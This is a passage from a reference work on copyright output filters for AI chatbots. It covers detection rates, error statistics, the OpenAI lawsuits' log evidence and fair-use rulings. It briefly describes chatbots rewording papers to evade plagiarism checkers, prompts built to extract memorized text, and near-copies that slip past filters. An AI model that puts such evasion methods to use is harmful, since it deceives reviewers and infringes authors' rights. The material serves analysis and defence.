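Newer models are better at avoiding detection when the user tells them to. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, used three chatbots to turn published health studies into three "new" papers. They had the chatbots change the wording, altered the data and corrected the remaining errors by hand, which took about two hours per paper. In August 2025, iThenticate gave the papers similarity scores of 26, 19 and 14 percent. No single source accounted for more than 5 percent, so the papers would not have raised concern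 under Springer Nature's guidance. Three papers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that the method can work.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 research papers. They submitted 36 of these to Turnitin, which identified none of them as plagiarized. When they gave GPT-4o both the original paper and the disguised version, it detected the plagiarism 89 percent of the time. When it had to find the original through an academic search engine first, its accuracy fell to 68.5 percent.

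All these experiments involved deliberately rewriting a source. A chatbot that regurgitates a page of a novel usually keeps most of the wording, so the Wikipedia results for exact copies are a better guide to how a checker would handle such output, provided the novel is in the database.

A test of five lesser-known services seems to show that some can detect paraphrases reliably. In *Automated detection of various types of plagiarism in academic papers*, Sharyhin, Klochko and Tverdokhlib submitted 50 student papers from the web and 712 paraphrases of them, then measured the average difference between the score for an original and the scores for its paraphrases. ExpertChat had the smallest difference, at 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one paper, it scored the original at 87 percent and ten paraphrases between 77 and 90 percent.

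However, a service that gave every text 87 percent would do even better on this measure, with a difference of 0. The researchers didn't submit any new, unpublished texts, so the test can't show whether ExpertChat recognizes paraphrases or gives everything a high score.

### Vendors' own studies of AI output

Companies that sell checkers have also published studies of how much AI models copy. These companies have a commercial interest in high figures, and the best-known studies are from early 2024, so they cover models that are now long out of date.

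Copyleaks (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, write 1,045 texts, averaging 412 words, on 26 subjects. It claimed that 59.7 percent of them contained "some form of plagiarized content". By its count, 45.7 percent contained identical text, 27.4 percent contained text with minor changes and 46.5 percent contained paraphrases.

These are shares of texts, not of words, so a text with one matching phrase could count as much as one with a copied page. Copyleaks concluded that most of GPT-3.5's content comes from earlier sources. But in the physics text with the most identical wording, only 27.0 percent was identical to a source.

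The average similarity score was 31.3 percent for physics and 0.9 percent for theater. One likely explanation is that Newton's laws can be stated in only a limited number of ways. Copyleaks didn't report scores for human-written answers to the same questions, which would have shown how much of the similarity was ordinary. As Axios' *New report* (2024) notes, the company's scoring method is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation.

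Patronus AI's *Introducing CopyrightCatcher, the first Copyright Detection API for LLMs* (2024) describes a tool much closer to a copyright filter. CopyrightCatcher looks for exact text from books in a model's output and highlights it. To promote it, the company tested four models with 100 prompts about popular books under US copyright. Half asked for a book's first passage, and half gave an excerpt to continue. An answer counted as a reproduction if it contained at least 100 characters copied exactly from the book. That is about 18 words, so an exact copy of the lighthouse sentence would count.

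By this measure, GPT-4 reproduced text for 44 percent of the prompts, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B for 22 percent, Llama 2 70B for 10 percent and Claude 2.1 for 8 percent. Patronus AI designed the prompts to provoke copying, and some used often-quoted lines, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users would see copied text. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Claude mostly refused when a prompt named the book, and Patronus AI therefore removed the titles from the excerpts it gave Claude.

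OpenAI's own filter may have affected the results for GPT-4. When Patronus AI asked for the first passage of a book, 32 percent of GPT-4's answers broke off after a few words. When it supplied an excerpt to continue, no answers broke off this way, and GPT-4 reproduced text for 60 percent of the prompts. Patronus AI attributes the broken-off answers to OpenAI's guardrails. This pattern fits the unconfirmed reading of Monaco's testimony that the filter mainly contains the openings of works.

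### Checking drafts before publication

Plagiarism checkers are most useful for AI-generated text that someone will review before it is published. At scholarly publishers, an editor uploads a manuscript to iThenticate, reads the report and decides whether the matches are acceptable. Manuscripts with AI-written paragraphs go through the same process. According to iThenticate, it checks 14 million documents a year.

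A magazine or marketing agency can also run an AI draft through a plagiarism checker. For a copyright check, the editor should keep quotations in the checker's report, hide very short matches and start with the longest one. If the passage comes from a news agency, the editor can find out whether the magazine has a license. If it comes from a novel, the editor can cut it, rewrite it or ask for permission.

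Filtering live chat with these services would be much harder, for several reasons.

Crossref charges its members $0.25 to $0.75 to check a document of up to 25,000 words, after 100 free checks a year. That is very little for a journal article, but checking a chatbot that writes a million answers a day would cost $250,000 a day even at the lowest price. Its operator could surely negotiate a better rate, but a Bloom filter costs almost nothing to run.

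Turnitin takes at least a few seconds to produce a report, according to Texas A&M University. That wait would bother a chatbot's user, though not an editor. If a student resubmits a paper, the new report can take 24 hours, because Turnitin delays it to keep the paper from matching its own earlier draft. BloomScrub's repeated checks would be impractical with such delays.

**Confidentiality.** A chatbot's answers can contain a user's medical details or a company's plans, and the operator would have to send all of them to another business to be checked. Some services also keep the texts. An extreme example is Viper, a checker that appeared to Foltýnek and colleagues to be owned by an essay mill, a business that sells essays to students. Under its 2016 terms, Viper would add each essay to a public database nine months after the check, so that other students could use it. Viper later shortened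 the period to three months, then removed the clause. An unpublished manuscript can be confidential too, but a publisher can check the terms before uploading it.

Crossref's service is open only to members that publish scholarly articles, and Turnitin sold only to institutions at the time of the 2020 study. Dupli Checker, a free service in the same study, accepted at most 1,000 characters per search.

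A chatbot's operator could still use a plagiarism checker to test its filter. The operator could remove personal information from a sample of answers and check them overnight, when a delay of a few minutes doesn't matter. If the checker found a long passage from a novel that the filter had missed, the operator could add the book to its reference corpus.

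## False alarms and missed copies

An output filter can make two kinds of mistake: it can flag an innocent answer, or it can let a copied passage through. Three rates describe how often this happens:

precision = (copied answers flagged) / (all answers flagged)

recall = (copied answers flagged) / (all copied answers)

false-positive rate = (innocent answers flagged) / (all innocent answers)

Precision, the share of flagged answers that contain copied text, is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, the share of innocent answers that are flagged. A filter that flags one innocent answer in 1,000 has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. If only one answer in 10,000 contains copied text, that filter will flag about ten innocent answers for every copied one, and its precision will be about 9 percent.

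### Moving the threshold

The operator controls these rates mainly by setting how long a match must be to count. The table shows invented results for a million answers, 1,000 of which contain a copied passage.

| Threshold | Copies caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 980 | 50,000 | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| 20 words | 850 | 2,000 | 30% | 85% | 0.2% |
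| 40 words | 500 | 50 | 91% | 50% | 0.005% |
| 100 words | 150 | 1 | 99% | 15% | 0.0001% |

Requiring a longer match quickly reduces false alarms, because long runs of words rarely coincide by chance, but it also misses more of the shorter copies. The best threshold depends on what the system does with a match. Many false alarms are acceptable in a coding assistant that only shows a link to the source, but not in a chatbot that deletes the answer, so the chatbot's operator will probably accept more missed copies.

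Real copied passages are often short. In the book authors' lawsuit, OpenAI (2026) reports that its expert found 14 passages from the authors' books in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. Twelve were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. A filter with the usual research threshold of 50 tokens, about 37 words, would have caught two of the 14, a recall of 14 percent, and one with a threshold of 100 words would have caught only one. However, these passages had already got past OpenAI's safeguards, and a filter is more likely to stop a long passage than a short one, so the passages ChatGPT would produce without a filter may well be longer.

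An operator can also require two kinds of evidence for a match. The news publishers suing OpenAI did this when they had to show which of their articles were in the company's training data. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* group count an article only if at least 80 percent of its three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The publishers remove quoted material first, so two reports of the same speech don't match just because they quote the same lines. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, uses one rule for exact copies and a looser one for revised versions.

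The publishers leave articles below these thresholds for a jury to decide. A filter could similarly block only the strongest matches and send weaker ones to a slower, more careful check.

### What causes false alarms

A lookup table can report a match that doesn't exist, but with enough memory these errors become very rare. Most false alarms probably come from real matches that don't matter.

| What matches | Example | Possible remedy | What the remedy may miss |
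|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | "as a result of the changes that took place in" | ignore phrases that occur in many works | a famous line that many books quote |
| Legal boilerplate | the standard notice on a book's copyright page | keep a list of permitted texts | original writing inside a permitted document |
| Public-domain text | the Gettysburg Address | remove old works from the reference corpus | a new translation of an old work |
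| Facts and listings | snowfall totals for a list of towns | ignore tables and lists | a list that someone selected or arranged creatively |
| Lawful quotation | a review that quotes two sentences of a novel | allow short passages in quotation marks | many short quotations that add up to a long extract |
| Text the user supplied | a novelist's own chapter with the spelling corrected | ignore text from the user's message | someone else's article that the user pasted in |
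| Standard code | a beginner's exercise such as "fizz buzz" | ignore functions that occur in many projects | a distinctive function that many projects have copied |

If a filter is meant to ignore text supplied by the user, the system has to keep track of which text came from the user. A chatbot that searches the web may put the articles it finds in the same prompt as the user's message. A filter that ignores everything in the prompt will then miss passages the model copies from those articles.

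Facts and listings matter most for news. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief in the publishers' lawsuits, lists some of the works the publishers are suing over, including sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, and Colorado snow totals for a day in October 2023. OpenAI argues that such works have little or no copyright protection. It has an interest in choosing the weakest examples from millions of articles, but they are still a problem for a filter, because a chatbot that correctly lists the snow totals in the same order will match the article almost exactly.

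Whether these matches count as errors depends on the filter's purpose. A match to the Gettysburg Address is correct if the filter is meant to find any text that also occurs elsewhere, but it is a false alarm if the filter is meant to find copying that an owner could object to. The same filter can have a precision of nearly 100 percent by the first standard and a very low one by the second. A company that publishes a precision figure needs to explain which standard its reviewers used.

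### How much ordinary writing overlaps

To choose a threshold, an operator needs to know how often harmless writing matches existing text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. "Non-adversarial" means the prompts were not designed to extract copied text. The researchers gave popular chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and searched a large collection of web text for passages of at least 50 characters that matched the chatbots' responses.

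For some kinds of task, up to 15 percent of the chatbots' text consisted of such matches. In the worst cases, all the text in an answer also appeared online. Human writing on the same tasks overlapped far less with online text. Careful prompting reduced the chatbots' average overlap but did not eliminate the worst cases.

A 50-character match is about nine words long. If 15 percent of a 400-word answer matches existing text, the answer could contain six such matches, all of them stock phrases. A filter with a 50-character threshold would flag a large share of ordinary answers.

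Chatbots' answers overlap with online text more than people's writing does, so ordinary English does not explain all of the overlap. But the gap doesn't prove that chatbots copy particular authors, because they may prefer conventional phrases that thousands of web pages share. The answers that appeared online in full are harder to explain this way, although a standard form letter could match completely without coming from any one author.

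The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the type of text. Ippolito and colleagues found that most summaries of US bills contain at least one phrase that their filter would block. An operator that measured the rate on short stories would badly underestimate how often its filter would block legal writing.

### When copying is rare

Even a very low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if copying is rare. In the publishers' lawsuits, OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of copied text in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Suppose a filter checks the same conversations and catches all 24. If it wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 100,000, it also produces 200 false alarms:

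precision = 24 / (24 + 200) ≈ 11%

More generally, if b is the share of conversations with copied text, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = (R × b) / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

The table shows the result for several false-positive rates, with a recall of 100 percent.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 20 million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.1% |
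| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 11% |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 55% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 92% |

A filter that checks each output separately has more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks whole conversations. According to OpenAI's brief in the authors' case, the 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs. At one false alarm per 100,000 outputs, the filter would produce 950 false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 2.5 percent. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator specifies whether it applies to outputs or conversations.

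A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the first filter flags 224 conversations, and a slower program compares each one with the original work and rejects common phrases, permitted texts and the user's own writing. If it removes 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps every copy, two false alarms remain and precision rises to 92 percent. The second check can be slow because it runs on only about one conversation in 90,000.

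Small rates also add up at the scale of a popular chatbot. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each person had one conversation, and copying occurred at the rate OpenAI's expert found, about 1,200 of those conversations would contain copied news text. A filter with one false alarm per 100,000 conversations would wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

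### What the OpenAI lawsuits measured

The 24 cases come from the largest public body of evidence on how often a chatbot copies text for ordinary users. Each side's experts searched ChatGPT logs for works in the lawsuits. The table lists their results as OpenAI reports them, except for the combined total, which comes from PPC Land.

| Works searched for | Whose expert | Sample | Cases found | Rate |
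|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 books | OpenAI's | 20 million conversations | 14 | 0.00007% |
| Books | the authors' side | 108 million conversations | 31 | 0.00003% |
| Articles by all the news publishers | OpenAI's | 20 million conversations | 24 | 0.00012% |
| *Times* and *Daily News* articles | the publishers' | not given | not given | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis articles | the publisher's | not given | not given | 0.00002% |
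| Center for Investigative Reporting articles | the publisher's | not given | not given | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept's articles | the publisher's | not given | not given | 0.000002% |
| News articles, all opening expert reports combined | both sides' | 108 million conversations | 68 | 0.00006% |

The publishers' very different rates are hard to compare because each publisher searched for its own articles. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, so ChatGPT has far more *Times* articles to copy. The samples probably differ too. One case in 20 million conversations is a rate of 0.000005 percent, so the Intercept's lower figure must come from a larger sample.

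Although they are opponents in court, the two sides arrived at similar rates. The four publishers' rates add up to 0.00014 percent, and OpenAI's expert found 0.00012 percent. Chance alone could account for a bigger difference, because the 95 percent confidence interval for a count of only 24 cases runs from about 15 to 36.

The copied passages were also short. The longest word-for-word copies of news articles that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. Each of the 14 book passages made up at most 0.017 percent of the book it came from. The public briefs don't give the shortest match that each expert counted, so the results can't show how often ChatGPT copied a single sentence.

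The rates look especially small because the denominator includes all kinds of conversations. Most people use ChatGPT for emails, recipes, code and other tasks where copying a news article would be very unlikely. In its objection to handing over the logs, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about output. If the 24 cases are among the remaining conversations, which number fewer than 2,000, then more than 1 percent of the potentially relevant conversations contain copied text. This higher rate is closer to the experience of users who ask about the news, while the rate across all 20 million conversations describes ChatGPT users in general.

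#### Tests that tried to produce copying

The experts also ran their own tests. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen news articles and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs. By a common statistical rule, zero cases in n independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 0.004 percent, or more than 30 times the rate in the real conversations. The outputs also weren't independent, since there were nearly 100 for each article. The result is good evidence that ordinary questions about old articles rarely lead to copying, but it can't confirm a rate as low as one in a million.

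Prompts designed to induce copying produced more of it. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 of them, aimed at 19 articles, and obtained an average of 2.3 percent of each article's text. Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis sent more than 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of their clients' articles. They recovered, on average, less than 4.4 percent of the text of those articles. OpenAI presents this as very little text for an extreme effort, and no ordinary user would send 250 million prompts. But the *Times* is suing over so many articles that close to 2.6 percent of them would be more than 150,000 articles.

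In the book case, the authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts. The longest unbroken passage they produced was 1,899 words from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62 percent of the novel, but the passage is long enough to reach any threshold a filter is likely to use.

These tests provide little evidence about the filter's recall. The publishers' experts used some models that aren't public and settings available only through OpenAI's developer interface. OpenAI doesn't specify in its briefs whether the Bloom filter was running during the tests. If it wasn't, the tests measured what the models had memorized, not what a ChatGPT user would see.

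#### What filtered logs can show

Logs from a filtered chatbot contain only the copying that got through, so they can't be used to measure how much the filter stopped. Suppose a model produced 240 copied passages, and the filter blocked 216 and let 24 through. The filter's recall, the share of copied passages it blocked, would be 90 percent. If it had blocked only six and let the same 24 through, its recall would be 20 percent, but the log would still contain 24 cases.

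The same problem affects the precision calculation, which should use the rate of copying before filtering. That rate can't be worked out from the 24 cases. If the filter encountered 240 copies and caught 216, one false alarm per 100,000 conversations would give it a precision of about 52 percent instead of 11 percent.

It isn't clear how many of the 20 million conversations went through the filter. The publishers originally asked for a larger sample covering December 2022 to November 2024, and the date OpenAI switched on the filter isn't public. The 20 million conversations and the 88 million older logs, which Bloomberg Law says predate the filter, add up to 108 million, the size of the larger sample in the table.

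Comparing copying with and without the filter in these logs isn't a fair test of the filter. If the 68 news cases include the 24 that OpenAI's expert found, the older logs contain 44 cases in 88 million conversations, or 0.00005 percent. That is less than half the rate in the 20 million sample, although a working filter should make copying rarer. However, the older logs contain no answers based on freshly fetched web pages, so they leave out one of the main ways a chatbot can copy news. ChatGPT's models and users also changed over this period, and different experts may have counted different things as copying.

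### The dispute over the sample

The publishers object to any use of the 20 million conversations as a representative sample. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs make four main complaints:

- **Deleted conversations.** They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued in December 2023, and kept deleting some after a court order in May 2025 to preserve them. The missing logs include conversations that users had deleted or held in ChatGPT's temporary mode.
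- **Replacements.** OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample because it had already deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 percent of the sample, though these two figures come to about 9 percent.
- **Too few web searches.** The publishers say the deletions and replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. The public version of the motion hides the actual share.
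- **Redactions.** OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less heavily redacted version in January 2026, a week before the end of the period for gathering evidence.

The replacements alone probably don't change the conclusion that copying is rare. Suppose two million conversations are missing and copying was ten times as common in them as in the rest. They would add about 24 cases, doubling the rate to 0.00024 percent. For the overall rate to reach even one in 10,000, about one in every 1,000 missing conversations would have to contain copied text.

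The shortage of web searches is a more serious problem. Chatbots can copy from the articles they fetch, so the copying rate in conversations with web searches could be very different. A sample with too few of these conversations would underestimate this kind of copying, and the 88 million older logs can't make up for the shortage.

The redactions could also hide copying. News articles contain many names, and a tool that removes personal information may delete them from the middle of a copied passage. A 40-word copy with two names removed could become three fragments, each too short for an expert's search to count. The publishers say that even the second version had redactions in their names and web addresses, which made their searches harder.

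The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, and to instruct the jury to accept that finding. This would go much further than excluding the sample, because it would replace a disputed measurement with an assumption in the publishers' favor.

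OpenAI rejects the accusations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) summarizes its August 2026 reply, in which OpenAI called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in US history. OpenAI has defended its deletions on privacy grounds, arguing that users who delete a chat should be able to trust that it is gone. It also told the court that the older logs come from the same body of conversations that the sample represents.

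The courts have ruled on access to the logs but not on their reliability. OpenAI proposed to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, finding that she had properly weighed users' privacy. In March 2026, Wang postponed ruling on an earlier request for sanctions.

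The July motion was still pending in September, when both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to PPC Land, the publishers omitted their claims about ChatGPT's output from their request against OpenAI because the court had not yet decided on sanctions. OpenAI's own timeline of the case, which runs to October 30, lists no decision on the motion. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by November 11 either.

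### Copies that get through

A filter that blocks exact copies can still miss many copies that a reader would recognize. The filter that Ippolito and colleagues tested stopped over 99.9 percent of exact copies, but many of the outputs it let through differed from the original by only a few words, even when the researchers made no attempt to get around the filter.

The number of these outputs that count as missed copies depends on how a copy is defined. On average, they fell below the researchers' cutoff for approximate memorization, but a looser cutoff would reclassify many of the filter's apparent successes as failures. A company that reports high recall should therefore say whether it tested the filter on near-copies.

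In a Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, an exact rule that required all 50 tokens to match would have missed nearly half of the passages they found by allowing up to five edits.

Shorter n-grams catch more of these near-copies, but they have a limit. If someone replaces e tokens in a passage of L tokens, the unchanged tokens form at most e + 1 runs, so

longest unchanged run ≥ (L − e) / (e + 1)

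Replacing five tokens in a copied 50-token passage leaves 45 unchanged tokens, split into at most six runs. These runs average at least 7.5 tokens, so at least one must be eight tokens or longer. A filter that looks for eight-token matches will therefore always find one, while a ten-token filter can miss the passage if the changes are evenly spaced. But eight tokens is only about six words, and many ordinary sentences share six words in a row with some earlier text. To catch every near-copy this way, the operator would have to accept a huge number of false alarms or add a second check.

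A copied passage can also escape because its source isn't in the reference corpus or because it is shorter than the threshold. These losses multiply. Suppose a filter's corpus contains 80 percent of the works that a model copies. Half of the copied passages from those works are long enough to count, and the matching rule recognizes 90 percent of the long ones. Then

recall = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36%

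A company could truthfully advertise the 90 percent, although the filter would miss nearly two thirds of the copying.

OpenAI's filter is designed to check outputs against only a subset of the training data, so it can miss copies of text outside that subset. Researchers have recovered long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models.

### Error rates that companies don't publish

None of the companies covered in this reference has published a full set of error rates for its filter. GitHub reports that less than 1 percent of Copilot's suggestions match public code, but this figure covers all matches, so it doesn't show how many were trivial or how many copies the filter missed. Microsoft publishes the text lengths that should trigger its detector, but not how often the detector responds correctly. Google, Amazon and Anthropic give no precision or recall for their filters. OpenAI hasn't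 released its figures on how often its filter finds a match.

The low rate of copying in OpenAI's logs is useful evidence about what users see, but it's unclear how much of it is due to the filter. There are other safeguards, and most users never ask for anything a model could copy.

Precision is fairly easy to measure. A company could take a random sample of the filter's matches, have reviewers decide which ones are real copies, and publish the share that are. With 400 matches, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. The company would have to keep a record of blocked answers, which could raise privacy concerns.

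Recall is much harder to measure from real conversations. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, reviewers would have to read more than 800,000 conversations to find one copied news passage. A more practical test would be for the company to run known passages through the filter, some exact and some with a few words changed, and count how many it catches. The test should include works from outside the reference corpus, because a test limited to works in the corpus will miss gaps in its coverage.

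The company could estimate the false-positive rate by running the filter on text known to be original, such as newly written letters, essays and programs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would have to run the filter on about three million independent texts without a single false alarm.

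## When matching text infringes copyright

A filter that flags a passage has found the same words in two texts. Getting from there to copyright infringement takes four more steps:

1. Copyright protects the source.
2. The matching part is the author's original expression.
3. The output takes enough of that expression.
4. No license or legal defense covers the copying.

If any step fails, the output doesn't infringe. A plaintiff also has to show that the text came from the work rather than arising independently, which is usually easy to show against an AI company. In the book authors' lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein held that the complaint "squarely alleges" that the company had access to the books and that ChatGPT's outputs were based on them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

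### Facts, notices and other free text

The first step depends mostly on dates and places, which a filter has to take from its records. In the United States it also depends on the author's employer, because copyright there doesn't cover what federal employees write as part of their jobs. A chatbot may therefore reproduce an entire National Weather Service forecast.

The second step fails for facts, even when the copying is undisputed. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a rival publisher had copied more than 1,300 listings from a telephone company's phone book, including four fake entries the company had planted to catch copyists. The Supreme Court still ruled for the publisher, because names and numbers are facts and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. A filter that checked text against the phone book would have flagged the copied listings anyway.

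The Colorado snow totals in the news publishers' lawsuit are like the listings in a phone book, facts that copyright doesn't protect. But copying a critic's whole list of the 50 best restaurants in Denver could infringe, even though each name on it is a fact, because choosing and ranking the restaurants takes judgment.

Standard wording also fails this step, so reproducing a book's copyright notice would not infringe. Lemley and Cooper point out that models often memorize this notice, even when they have memorized nothing else in the book, because the same notice appears in so many books.

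### No number of words is safe

The third step is to test for substantial similarity, which US courts do in different ways. Federal courts in the western states first compare the works on objective criteria, then ask how an ordinary person would respond to them. Courts in New York ask whether the defendant took so much of what pleases a lay audience that the taking was wrongful. Neither approach requires identical wording, so changing three words of the lighthouse sentence won't avoid infringement if copying it exactly would infringe.

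It can be hard to determine whether copyright protects a short, distinctive lyric. In 2017, two songwriters sued Taylor Swift because the chorus of "Shake It Off", about players who play and haters who hate, resembled a line in a song they had written for the group 3LW. A district judge dismissed the case, finding the line too banal to protect. An appeals court revived it in 2019 because the judge had ruled on originality too early. The parties settled in 2022 without a final ruling on whether copyright covered the line. Microsoft's 11-word threshold for lyrics would not have flagged the chorus, because the two songs share only very short runs of words.

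Many people believe that copying is lawful below some limit, such as 50 words or 10 percent of a work. The U.S. Copyright Office tells the public that no such rule exists, and court decisions bear this out:

- In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from the 200,000-word manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs, or 0.15 percent. The quotations included Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon, which the court considered the heart of the book, and the magazine printed them before the book came out.
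- In *Infopaq* (2009), the European Court of Justice considered a Danish press-monitoring service that stored each search term with the five words on either side, in effect an 11-gram. The court held that even 11 words can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation.

Some copying is too slight to matter, which lawyers call *de minimis*, and the Copyright Office does not register titles or other short phrases. But whether copying is too slight depends on the words and the work as well as the length, so a filter set at 50 words may let through shorter copies that still infringe.

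### A retold plot

An output can also infringe when a filter finds no match. Copyright covers a novel's plot and characters if they are detailed enough, but not its general idea. In *Nichols v. Universal*, a 1930 decision that CopyBench quotes, Judge Learned Hand warned against letting a plagiarist escape by making small changes. He still ruled for the film studio, because its film and the earlier play had little in common beyond a feud between a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry.

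Judge Stein has reached opposite results on two kinds of summary. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, alleged that ChatGPT produced abridged versions of its articles. In April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* in the Southern District of New York, Stein held that these versions were not substantially similar to the articles as a matter of law and permanently dismissed the claim.

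OpenAI then asked him to treat summaries of novels the same way, and in October 2025 he refused. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about George R.R. Martin's books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). The second ruling only allowed the authors to pursue the claim, so OpenAI may still win. OpenAI argues the summaries are no different from those anyone can read for free online.

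The two rulings are consistent because a summary of a news article mostly repeats facts, which nobody owns, while a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* repeats characters and events that Martin invented. An output filter that compares words would treat both summaries as original text.

### Quotations, permission and fair use

Suppose a chatbot writes a review of a novel and quotes two sentences to show that the dialogue is stilted. The first three steps may all succeed, but US law names criticism as a typical purpose of fair use. The quotation is short and supports an argument, and the review doesn't substitute for the novel. If the user had instead asked for the novel's first chapter, there would be no criticism to justify the copying. Both answers could contain the same two sentences, so a filter that checks only for those sentences can't distinguish the review from the copied chapter.

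A match may also point to the wrong owner. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper critic's whole paragraph, including two sentences quoted from a novel, the novelist has little basis for complaint, but the critic may have a good claim. A filter that checks only against novels would flag the two quoted sentences, which are lawful, and miss the rest.

Permission can be as hard to establish as fair use. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that news publishers gave them an implied license by putting articles on the open web. The publishers reply that copyright does not require owners to opt out, and that they objected anyway through their terms of use, crawler blocks and lawsuits (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)).

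### How courts have treated limits on output

Training a model involves copying the training data, and whether that copying is fair use may depend partly on how much of the data reaches users. An output filter could therefore also help a developer defend the copies it made during training.

The main precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case. Google had scanned millions of books without permission to make them searchable. In 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use, and Google's limits on what users could read were important to its reasoning. A search showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page long, and repeating the search returned the same snippets. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or collections of short poems,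 where a few lines might be all a reader needs.

Google had copied every word of each book but showed the public very little. Researchers working for the authors searched for weeks and recovered at most 16 percent of a book, in scattered pieces. The court concluded that the third fair-use factor, the amount copied, depends on how much text the public can read as a substitute for the book.

OpenAI applies the same distinction to later cases. The appeals court ruled against TVEyes, which let subscribers watch an unlimited number of television clips, and against the Internet Archive, which let people read whole books for free. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI also compares the 16 percent in the Google case with the average of less than 4.4 percent that the publishers' experts extracted from the articles that yielded any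 text.

This comparison helps OpenAI less than it appears to. Each of Google's snippets was about 37 words long on a 300-word page. A persistent user could find neighboring snippets by searching for different terms, but the blocked snippets left a gap on every page. The 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones* that the book authors' expert extracted from OpenAI's models fill more than six pages without a gap, and a reader would get far more from them than from the same number of words in scattered snippets. However, the expert needed millions of prompts, most of which included text from the books.

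#### Kadrey and Bartz

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco each ruled that training AI models on books was fair use on the facts before them. Both noted how little copied text appeared in the output.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered tests designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce their training text. No test produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, which Chhabria considered too little to affect the market for them. He did not set that amount as a legal limit.

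The evidence also covered only the plaintiffs' books. Llama 3.1 70B retained almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey, but it can reproduce the first Harry Potter novel. If J.K. Rowling had been a plaintiff, this part of Meta's defense would have been much weaker. Meta could not have relied on an output filter either, because it publishes Llama's weights.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* deals more directly with filters, because Judge William Alsup took note of Anthropic's filtering software. The authors did not claim that infringing output had reached users, and Alsup wrote that if it had, they "would have a different case". He assumed, as they contended, that the models held compressed copies of their books. By his reasoning, training can be fair use even if the model has memorized a work, at least when the copy stays inside the system.

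However, neither judge held that a filter makes training lawful, and a filter does not prevent some kinds of harm. Chhabria thought AI-written books might flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones, a theory called market dilution. He ruled for Meta partly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of it. A new romance novel by a chatbot can compete with existing ones without copying a sentence, so a filter would let it through.

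#### The Copyright Office's view

In its 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office takes the view that the amount a developer copied should count less against fair use if effective safeguards keep the model from outputting protected parts of the training data. The Office had received conflicting evidence about how well such safeguards work, so a developer would probably need test results showing that its own are effective. Most developers publish very few such results.

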